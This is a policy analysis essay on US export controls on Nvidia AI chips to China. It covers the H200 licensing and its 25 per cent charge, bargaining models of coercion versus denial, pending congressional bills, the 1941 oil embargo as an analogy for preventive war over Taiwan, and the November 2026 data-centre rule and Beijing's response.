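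In May Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten buyers but that none had received a chip. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reported that in late August Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China.

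Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China then rose sharply, to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent (Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

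Nvidia did not say how many chips it had sold, but at an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000. That is less than 2 per cent of the Institute for Progress's estimate of 4.6 million H100-equivalents for China in 2026, so the exports so far have done little to weaken denial. The full 879,000 would have weakened it much more, because they equal about 19 per cent of that estimate.

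Beijing's reluctance was one reason for the slow start. Esposito and Sergi write that China's government reportedly indicated it would approve H200 purchases only in exceptional circumstances, and that it worried about Nvidia's ability to track the hardware. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the chip, according to Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*.

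Chinese companies and their government seem to have wanted different things. The companies needed computing power immediately, while the government also had to consider its domestic chipmakers and the risk that Washington would cut off supplies again. Since officials in Beijing control the rare earths, their view matters most in a bargain between the two states. A government that tells its companies not to buy a chip is unlikely to offer much for the right to buy it, although it could be feigning indifference so that it can concede less.

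### What the United States obtained from China

The clearest American gain is revenue. If the tariff applied to the whole $2.4 billion, it brought in $600 million that quarter. The money came from sales, and either Nvidia or its customers may have borne the cost, depending on how far Nvidia raised its prices.

A concession from the Chinese government is harder to find. Reuters calls the licensing arrangement an agreement "negotiated by Washington and Beijing" and notes that Trump eased the curbs after meeting Xi Jinping. But the White House's published list of truce terms did not include the H200, and the January rule required nothing of Beijing. Trump may have eased the curbs to help preserve the truce, or in return for a private promise. If he was seeking easier access to minerals, he gained little, because rare-earth shipments were still far below their earlier level a year after the truce.

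The H20 and H200 cases therefore provide different evidence. Allowing H20 sales may have been part of an exchange between governments, in which the United States regained supplies it had recently lost. With the H200, the United States appears to have decided to loosen a denial control and collect a fee.

A fee gives officials a reason to approve more sales. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered all 879,000 chips at $30,000 each, the tariff would have raised about $6.6 billion. This incentive makes a promise of continued supply more believable, but it also makes it harder to treat each licence purely as a security decision.

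### A security rule with a price

Companies can start to see a control as a cost of doing business once the government has charged for an exception. Huang told the lawmakers that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for the same 25 per cent on sales of Blackwell chips, and that selling Blackwells to China would be good for America, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Nvidia has a commercial interest in this view, but the answer shows that the government had given it reason to think of a percentage as the price of selling the next generation of chips.

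Critics doubt that officials kept the security review separate from the wish to sell. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 per cent. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this called into question whether the Commerce Department had conducted any serious review (AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026)). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

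The Commerce Department replies that the January rule added significant security requirements that an applicant must meet to avoid a presumption of denial. Officials approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies had applied to ship by May, which gives this some support, though they may not have finished reviewing the rest. A company's presence on the Pentagon's list also does not show that the armed forces would use its H200s, because the listed companies run large shopping, search and messaging businesses.

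Whether or not the review was sound, allied governments have grounds to ask what its purpose was. Washington is pressing the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales of chipmaking machines so that China cannot make advanced chips, while approving exports of advanced chips to China and collecting a quarter of their value. A defender could answer that a finished chip gives China computing power for a few years, while a machine lets it make chips for much longer. This distinction is reasonable, but it is harder to explain to a company that must give up the sale.

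### Older chips

The strongest reply to the incompatibility argument is that the value of denial falls as a chip ages. American companies move on to newer hardware, China makes better chips at home, and *v* shrinks until the United States gains more from a sale than from denial. Kessler defended the H200 decision this way in a Bureau of Industry and Security announcement, saying that "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology". On this view, Washington can deny China the newest chips and bargain with older ones.

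However, a chip's age alone is a worse test than what the buyer could otherwise obtain, and in what quantity. An H200 may be older than what American companies buy, but it is still scarce in China, where Huawei cannot produce enough accelerators to meet demand. A large stock of older chips can also run many copies of an AI model at once.

The H200 also becomes less useful for bargaining as withholding it does less to hold China back. If Huawei could make an equivalent in large numbers, Washington could safely sell the H200, but Beijing would have no reason to make concessions to get it. A bargain is possible only while China values the chips more than the United States values withholding them.

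Civilian uses can create that difference. Suppose a shipment is worth 60 to China, 40 from medicine, business and research and 20 from military uses. If the United States counts only the military part as its own loss, both sides can gain from any concession worth between 20 and 60. If American officials fear that China's commercial AI will also strengthen its army, or regard a richer China as a threat in itself, their estimated loss rises towards 60 and the room for a bargain disappears. Some of the disagreement over the H200 is about the size of this loss. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, warned Congress that the sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization", which implies a military share much larger than a third.

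Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that a policy centred on hardware no longer fits the technology, and that export controls alone will largely fail to slow China. If so, the United States gives up less than it thinks by selling chips, but China should also be willing to offer less in return. Chinese companies' efforts to buy, rent and smuggle Nvidia chips suggest that hardware still matters a lot to them.

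### Verified limits on military AI

The third step of the argument assumes that China can offer nothing to remove the reason for denial, but an agreement limiting military uses of AI could in principle do so. Suppose withholding a shipment is worth 100 to the United States when it cannot tell how China will use the chips, but only 15 when inspectors can confirm that the army will not use them. With *g* at 20, China's concession makes the promise to supply the chips believable.

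Neither side can be sure the other will keep such an agreement, the same difficulty that first led Washington towards denial. Inspectors can visit a building to confirm that the chips are there. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would go further by requiring companies to verify that chips remain in authorised locations. But an accelerator in an authorised location can train a medical model and a targeting system on the same day. A developer could also train a model on inspected chips and copy it to chips that no inspector has seen.

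Inspectors would therefore need information about the work itself, perhaps from records of large training runs, and China would have to let foreigners examine sensitive computing. Its companies accepted end-use checks after the threat of October 2022, but those were occasional visits by officials to confirm that goods had arrived. China's reported worry about tracking features in Nvidia's hardware suggests that it would resist more intrusive checks.

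The two governments have not publicly tried such a bargain. In September 2026 they were planning their first official AI talks of Trump's second term, with Bessent leading the American side. Pao (2026), in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks*, reports that the agenda included monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, sharing threat intelligence between AI laboratories, and American complaints about the copying of models. Co-operation on these matters could build some confidence, but it would not show Washington how the Chinese army uses its computing power.

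### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Another defence of the sales is that they keep American companies at the centre of the industry, which is a separate aim from coercion or denial. Developers write AI software with a particular chipmaker's programming tools, and Nvidia's are the most widely used. A Chinese developer who switches to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and retest code. If Nvidia keeps its Chinese customers, Huawei has less revenue and fewer users to help it improve.

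Lutnick gave this reason for the H20 decision in July 2025, saying he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Kessler said that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang argued the commercial case in an April 2026 interview, saying that conceding the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)).

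A policy of making China depend on American chips could help with later coercion, because a customer with no good alternative has more to lose from a cut-off. In the meantime, though, it weakens Washington's bargaining position. If the United States wants China to buy American chips, a threat to withhold them is less believable, and permission to buy them is a poor reward for a concession because China can wait for the United States to allow the sales anyway.

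The policy also depends on China's willingness to buy the chips. Beijing has heard American officials say the sales are meant to slow its domestic industry, and limiting purchases is the natural response. Amodei objects that China will build its own chips anyway and that sales only help it in the meantime. His objection is harder to dismiss when the Chinese government is turning away chips that its own companies have ordered.

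Steady supply matters too. Within 20 months, Washington restricted the H20, cleared it, and opened the way to sales of the H200, which Nvidia then stopped making. A Chinese company choosing hardware for a five-year project would be rash to rely on such a supplier. Esposito and Sergi argue that each reversal makes the United States less credible as a supplier and speeds up the move to self-sufficiency that the policy was supposed to prevent.

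Sales have been too small to create much dependence. Huang told Congress that the Chinese market Nvidia had left behind was worth about $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter. Even in its best quarter under the new licences, Nvidia sold less than a tenth of that quarterly figure. The dependence theory has therefore not been fairly tested, but the caps, charges and sudden changes that prevented a fair test were part of American policy.

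### Who can make a promise that lasts

A president can lift a chip control quickly but cannot easily guarantee that it will stay lifted. BIS issued the H200 rule without public notice or comment and could restore the presumption of denial just as fast, or refuse individual licences. China therefore has reason to value delivered chips much more than a commitment to future supply.

Several bills in Congress would reduce the president's discretion. The table describes them as separate bills.

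| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give Congress 30 days to review and possibly block licences for advanced AI chips; require refusal for chips more powerful than the H200 | Passed a House committee in January 2026; added to the Senate's defence bill in July |
| MATCH Act | Ban exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to the whole of China and press allies to do the same | Introduced in the House in April 2026; added to the defence bill in July |
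| Chip Security Act | Require companies to verify that advanced chips remain in authorised locations | Added to the defence bill in July 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Apply export controls to chips that foreign customers use over the internet | Passed the House by 369 to 22 in January 2026 |
| SAFE Chips Act | Keep existing chip restrictions in place for 30 months | Proposed |
| GAIN AI Act | Give American customers first access to chips before any export | Passed the Senate within the previous defence bill; dropped from the final text |

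China's government condemned the July additions as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). None of the bills had become law by 4 December 2026, despite the agreement to attach three of them, including the 18-month bar on Blackwell-class sales, to the annual defence bill. That day the chairmen of the two House committees that had questioned Huang urged Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year. The GAIN AI Act was dropped from the previous defence bill after the White House resisted it, so even a late agreement can still fail.

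Congressional review would make American promises harder to believe even where it left sales legal. Suppose China thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the president will approve chips as promised and a 60 per cent chance that Congress will let the approval stand. If the two are independent, the chance of relief is 48 per cent. If the control does a harm of 100 and has a 95 per cent chance of continuing after defiance, the most Washington could extract falls from 75 to 43. The real effect might be smaller, because if the procedure followed the one for arms sales, a president could veto an attempt to block a licence, and Congress would more often delay a sale than stop it.

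An outright ban passed by Congress would suit strategic denial better than an agency rule. Allies and companies could rely on it more, and no president could trade the newest chips for soybean purchases or a share of the proceeds without going back to Congress. The ban would also make it harder to bargain for something valuable from China, such as verified limits on military AI, because the president could no longer promise relief without lawmakers' approval.

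A ban that applied only to chips above the H200 would let Congress deny China the best hardware by law while the president bargained with older products, much as Carter's officials tried to do with goods outside the CoCom embargo. An 18-month limit would not make the ban coercive, because the ban would expire on schedule whatever China did. Beijing would have little reason to make concessions for Blackwell chips if it expected Congress to let the ban lapse, and even less if it expected Congress to renew it.

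## How each aim affects escalation

A state that uses export controls for coercion lets its rival end the dispute by complying. The dispute may get much worse first, because the rival can make threats of its own. Under strategic denial, the rival cannot regain its supplies by changing its conduct, so it has to accept the loss, retaliate, develop substitutes, evade the controls or use force.

### Threats, counter-threats and gaps

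In a coercive dispute, each side tries to make refusing worse for the other than agreeing. Suppose Washington imposes a control that does Beijing 30 units of harm and demands a concession that would do 20. Beijing could comply, or it could cut off a mineral, doing Washington 50 units of harm, and demand an end to the control. Washington could then back down or add another control. Each round gives both sides more reason to settle but also increases the harm if they don't, and leaders who have set a public deadline may find it hard to let it pass without acting. The 2025 disputes over rare earths and chip-design software escalated this way and ended within weeks because each government was willing to withdraw the measures it had imposed.

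Denial usually escalates a dispute more slowly than coercion, as the exporter closes gaps in its controls. A Chinese company that cannot buy restricted chips may rent them from data centres in Malaysia. If Washington then restricts data centres there, Beijing can treat the new rule as another hostile act. The dispute now involves a third government, even though neither side has made a threat.

A state facing denial can also try coercion, by threatening to harm the exporter unless it lifts the control. Success depends on how much the exporter values the control. Suppose withholding the newest chips is worth 100 units to the United States. A mineral cut-off that does 60 units of harm will not get the chips released, but it might get a rule worth 20 suspended. Retaliation can be worthwhile even if it restores no supplies, because it can serve as a warning against the next control.

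Such retaliation can spread through supply chains. China imposed targeted export controls on Japan in January 2026. Over the first two months, its exports of the controlled products to Japan fell by 43 per cent and its rare-earth shipments by 78 per cent. CSIS expects a long disruption to reach American industry, because Japanese firms process Chinese materials for American manufacturers of weapons, cars and chips.

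Substitution is the least provocative response. It takes years, and it hurts the exporter mainly by ending future sales.

### What the target believes

A rival responds to the aim it thinks a control has, whatever the exporter intended. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record 2009), a study for the US Army War College, makes this point about deterrence, one form of coercion: "Deterrence lies in the mind of the deterree, not the deterrer." The table sets out the possible combinations of intended and perceived aims.

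| The exporter's real aim | What the target thinks the aim is | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Coercion | Threats and counter-threats, then a deal if the price is bearable |
| Coercion | Strategic denial | The target concedes nothing, and the exporter adds pressure |
| Strategic denial | Coercion | The target offers concessions, gets no relief and is less trusting afterwards |
| Strategic denial | Strategic denial | Substitution, evasion or retaliation, with little bargaining over the control itself |

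Escalation is most wasteful when a target mistakes coercion for denial. The coercer would lift the controls in return for concessions, but the target refuses to make them because it thinks the controls will never be lifted. The coercer then takes the refusal for defiance and tightens the controls, which seems to confirm the target's belief.

The word a government uses for a control is a poor guide to what it believes the control is for. In November 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called new American chip restrictions "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). In the same answer, he accused the United States of holding back China's high-tech industries, which is a complaint about denial. CSIS says that in 2022 Beijing likewise saw the controls as economic coercion intended to hobble its technological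 rise.

A government's next actions are a better guide to how it interprets a control. Beijing would have reason to ask for or offer terms if it thought a control was negotiable, and would put its effort into doing without the goods if it thought the control was permanent. China has done both, perhaps because its officials are unsure of the aim or because they see different aims in different American controls.

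### The argument for preventive war

The most serious claim about denial is that it could lead a rival to attack while it still can. Much of the theory comes from the political scientist Dale Copeland. Liberal writers on international relations generally expect trade to discourage war, because war would interrupt it. Realists reply that dependence on trade makes a state vulnerable and may tempt it to seize what it needs. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on his book *Economic Interdependence and War*, Copeland accepts both arguments and adds another factor, "a state's expectations of the future trade and investment environment".

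Copeland (2022), in *When Trade Leads to War*, argues that a state that expects to keep trading grows stronger through trade and has reason to be cautious. If it comes to expect a cut-off, it foresees economic and then military decline, and may use force to secure its supplies. Its aggression then gives other countries new grounds to restrict trade. Copeland thinks Japan was caught in this spiral in the 1930s.

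The theory is hard to test because nobody can measure expectations directly. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that such accounts do not trace expectations to objective features of the international system. An analyst could therefore infer leaders' pessimism from their decision to go to war, which would make the explanation circular. Monteiro and Debs also say that the large, rapid economic shifts that might justify a preventive war are extremely rare. Law & Liberty's *How should we assess the democratic way of war on Memorial Day?*, a review of Copeland's book, recommends using the theory to raise questions about why wars happen instead of testing it as a model.

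Applied to export controls, the argument for preventive war has three premises:

1. The target expects its position to decline.
2. No concession it could accept would stop the decline.
3. Attacking now would leave it better off than attacking later or keeping the peace.

Denial comes close to guaranteeing that no concession will help, but even a certain and unavoidable decline does not make war worthwhile.

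Suppose a government values its present position at 100 and expects denial to reduce that to 70. It gives itself an even chance of winning a war, and values victory at 90 and defeat at 10. The expected value of war is then 50, so the government does better to accept denial. War would be the better choice only if the government expected denial to reduce the value of its position below 50.

### The oil embargo of 1941

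Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and from 1940 the United States gradually tightened its controls on oil and scrap metal exports. In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern French Indochina, which let them threaten Malaya, Singapore and the Dutch East Indies. On 26 July the United States froze Japanese assets in American banks, which effectively cut off trade and oil, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The embargo deprived Japan of 80 per cent of the oil it needed, and Japan predicted that its fuel oil would run out in two years.

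The embargo looks like coercion because the United States set conditions for ending it. Japan would have to leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdraw its forces from China and Indochina. In Schelling's terms, the United States was telling Japan to go back as well as to stop.

The economic pressure on Japan could also be called denial. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports Record's view that the campaign makes sense only as a defensive measure, "weakening Japan in anticipation of inevitable war". If war was coming anyway, withholding Californian oil would leave the Japanese navy with less fuel to fight it.

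In a third account, one official's decisions turned adjustable pressure into a fixed cut-off. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* attributes the complete embargo to Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state. President Roosevelt later left it in place, apparently because he feared that reversing it would make him look like an appeaser. Lehmann (2009) disputes that the embargo was accidental, arguing that it was deliberate and grew out of American policy since the early years after the First World War. But a deliberate embargo can serve either coercion or strategic denial.

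The embargo is probably best described as coercion with a demand so large that it worked like denial. Japan could have ended it, but only by abandoning its empire. In the inequality used earlier, even a perfectly credible threat and promise (*t* = 1 and *a* = 1) cannot extract a concession that the target thinks is more harmful than the embargo, and Japan's leaders thought giving up the empire would be worse. A better assurance would not have solved this problem, but a smaller demand, such as withdrawal from Indochina alone, might have. Nobody can know whether Japan would have accepted it.

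Japan's position in the autumn of 1941 closely matches the argument for preventive war. Its leaders could estimate when their fuel would run out, rejected the only concession on offer and believed their position would worsen with time. They could also replace the lost supply by seizing oil in the Dutch East Indies. Record describes the attack on Pearl Harbor as a flanking raid to support that conquest.

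Japan's leaders could choose war without thinking they would probably win. About two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Yamamoto, who commanded the Japanese fleet, warned against starting a war "with so little chance of success". American officials misjudged Japan's decision. Acheson said no rational Japanese could expect an attack on the United States to bring anything but disaster. He was right about the war, but Japan's leaders were comparing it with a peace they also considered disastrous.

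The embargo may explain when Japan attacked better than it explains why the war happened. Record considers Japanese aggression the root cause of the conflict and thinks Japan's ambitions and its alliance with Germany had probably made war with the United States inevitable by the end of 1941.

### Whether denial could lead China to attack Taiwan

Copeland applied his theory to Taiwan in August 2022, about six weeks before BIS issued the chip rule. At the time, China relied on Taiwan for more than 90 per cent of its high-tech chips. Copeland warned that if Chinese officials suspected the United States might cut off this supply, they might decide to take the island at once to avoid long-term decline. He cited a prominent Chinese economist who had argued in June that China should seize Taiwan's chip plants if it faced sanctions like those on Russia.

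The October rule did part of what Copeland had warned against. It stopped Taiwanese fabs from making the most advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, but allowed most other sales. China had not attacked Taiwan by December 2026. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because most of China's foreign trade continued and its leaders had no reason to expect a general embargo.

**Expected decline.** China's leaders have reason to think their shortage of advanced chips is temporary. Pottinger, in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, dates their ambition for a world-leading chip industry to guidelines issued in 2014. China planned to meet 70 per cent of its demand from domestic production by 2025, and later set a target of 80 per cent by 2030. Pottinger supports export controls but expects them to delay China's acquisition of technology more than deny it. In the example above,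 a government that expects to recover might value peace at 85 instead of 70, which makes war even less attractive.

The expectation that China will recover is less reassuring if AI can turn a short lead into a lasting one. That possibility makes denial most attractive to the United States, but it also gives China its best reason to act early. If Chinese leaders believed that a few years without enough computing power would leave them at the mercy of the United States, they might expect a future so bad that even a poor chance in war could look better.

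Beijing has not acted as if the next few years of computing power would decide its fate. In 2026 it discouraged its companies from buying H200s that Washington was willing to sell. A government that believed this would probably have taken the chips and worried about its domestic chipmakers later.

If the aim is denial, the United States will accept no concession from China in exchange for lifting the controls. But it has reversed its policy on selling Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China, so China may hope that the controls will be eased anyway, which gives it a reason to wait. A law barring sales of the newest chips would remove some of that hope, and how much would depend on how long the ban lasted.

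**Advantage in acting now.** Japan could hope to capture working oil wells, but an invader would gain little from Taiwan's fabs. Pottinger points out that even undamaged fabs would need Taiwanese workers, as well as daily support and materials from companies in the United States, Japan and other democracies. If losing the fabs reduces the value of victory from 90 to 70, the value of war in the example falls from 50 to 40.

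The wells comparison leaves out one motive for attacking Taiwan, which is to cut off the American supply of AI chips. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips, and a war could wreck its plants. Some people in Taiwan call the island's chip industry a "silicon shield" because an attack would damage China's economy too. Denial weakens this protection, at least for AI chips, because the more completely Washington bars China from Taiwan's best chips, the less China loses if the plants are destroyed. Pottinger doubts that the shield deters Beijing in any case, and thinks semiconductors are unlikely to be a main factor in a decision to invade.

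Denial can also make war less attractive to China by leaving it with a weaker army. If denial reduced China's chance of victory from 50 to 40 per cent, war in the example would be worth only 34. A government that expects its army to keep falling behind has some reason to go to war sooner, but chip controls don't create a deadline like the one Japan faced as its navy used up its oil. Installed accelerators keep working for years, and China can make the older chips that many weapons use.

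Copeland and Pottinger disagree about how China's dependence affects the risk of escalation. Copeland fears that a dependent China would feel trapped if it expected to lose its supplies, while Pottinger wants to prolong its dependence so that its leaders would expect a war to harm them badly. Both would still keep advanced chipmaking equipment from China without stopping the general flow of chips, although Pottinger would withhold chips for advanced weapons, supercomputers and surveillance.

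China's position in 2026 was therefore much less dangerous than Japan's in 1941. It would become more dangerous if Beijing concluded that AI would soon settle the balance of power and that China could not catch up in time.

### China's responses, 2022 to 2024

China responded mildly to the October 2022 controls. It condemned them, brought a case at the World Trade Organization and continued to allow American end-use checks. Dependence may have been one reason for its caution, since a government that still needs foreign chips has to consider what a rival might withhold next. Copeland noted that after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan that August, Beijing restricted mainly Taiwanese farm exports and carefully left semiconductors alone.

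In 2023 China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in chips and military equipment, and for graphite. The American chip controls of October 2022 may have affected only when China used such tools and on which materials, because it was already preparing them. In 2020 it passed an export control law that it modelled heavily on the American system, according to CSIS. In a speech that year, quoted by Pottinger, Xi Jinping called for the world to depend more on Chinese supply chains as "a powerful countermeasure and deterrent capability" against foreign cut-offs.

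The evidence of retaliation is stronger for December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security expanded its controls that month in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). In *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, CSIS judged the new measures broadly consistent with the aims of the 2022 controls, which included choking off China's access to the future of AI. The same month, China barred exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States in principle, tightened its checks on graphite, and banned dual-use exports to American military users.

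The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) describes the minerals ban as retaliation for the widening chip curbs. The timing and the choice of a single target both support this. China was also well placed to retaliate because it produced 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium.

China's responses escalated from protests to licence requirements to a ban. China may have been reacting to widening American controls, or it may have acquired better tools and more confidence in using them. Three episodes are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

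### The data-centre rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round the chip controls by renting computing power abroad. It took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

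BIS set the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, added up across all the chips that serve such customers. An H100 has about 16,000 units, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s. That is little more than 2 per cent of the 32,000 a developer would need for a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among them. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

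BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion to China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are also exempt, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

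The rule is a form of denial towards China, since BIS made no demand of Beijing and said it wanted to prevent companies from circumventing existing restrictions. It also has a coercive element towards other countries, because the Commerce Department threatened those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or Entity List designations. A government in South-East Asia can avoid these penalties by policing its data centres, but China has no comparable way to regain access.

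### Signs of American restraint

The rule came out during a dispute between two cabinet secretaries. Treasury Secretary Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips to China. On 16 November President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have delayed those restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Trump also said he understood both sides.

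If Trump was right, the prospect of a Chinese reaction had deterred the United States from tightening controls aimed at denial, at least for a time. Earlier in 2026, CSIS reported a wider pause, saying that since the truce Washington had effectively put on hold all export control actions that could affect China.

But Trump was speculating about Lutnick's motives, and his remark concerned one company, not the new rule. The Commerce and Justice Departments gave a different account that evening. They said Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and requested Nvidia's records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month.

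Domestic politics may also explain why the pause ended. Before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. In its announcement, BIS said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule.

### Beijing's response

On 17 November, China's commerce ministry said the restrictions departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Outsiders cannot check the ministry's claim because the governments have published no understanding about overseas data centres. However, CSIS reported an implicit American commitment in June 2025 to hold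 back new controls, which could be part of what Beijing meant.

Xi nevertheless gave Trump a rare airport welcome in Shenzhen the next day. They held talks on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and Xi said the two sides should manage their disagreements to keep them from escalating (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026).

China could then have retaliated simply by letting its one-year suspension of the minerals ban, made under the truce, expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, Xinhua reported. It kept its ban on exports to American military users in place, as it had during the previous year, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

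China chose not to use a means of retaliation it had available, which shows that a denial measure need not bring immediate retaliation even when Beijing calls it a breach of trust. This restraint does not show that China accepted the rule. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that China was having "some patience" while Washington decided what to do, and that China still had many options. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but retained a "re-escalation switch".

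Beijing had reasons for patience that had little to do with the rule's severity. It wanted to keep the truce's tariff relief, and Xi had to prepare for a leadership congress in 2027. Trump and Xi were also due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in December. China may have decided on the extension before the rule appeared, since the two governments had agreed to it in September (Rao, 2026, *Washington and Beijing extend trade truce despite simmering tensions*).

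Chinese officials may also have blamed only part of the American government. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that they attributed the new curbs to divisions inside the administration and saw Trump as their best option. If so, they thought they might still get a denial measure changed, and they had reason to avoid a quarrel with the person most likely to relax it.

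China had responded more forcefully in August to measures by the US communications regulator and the Department of Homeland Security. It tightened controls on drone-part exports to the United States and put six American organisations on a countermeasures list. Its commerce ministry called this response "generally restrained", according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). The truce alone therefore cannot explain why China held back in November.

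The damage from the data-centre rule had also barely begun. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that by 5 December the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. The firm thought Chinese laboratories might respond by training models at home and running them abroad. Existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers. That deadline falls three weeks after China's suspension of the minerals ban is due to end.
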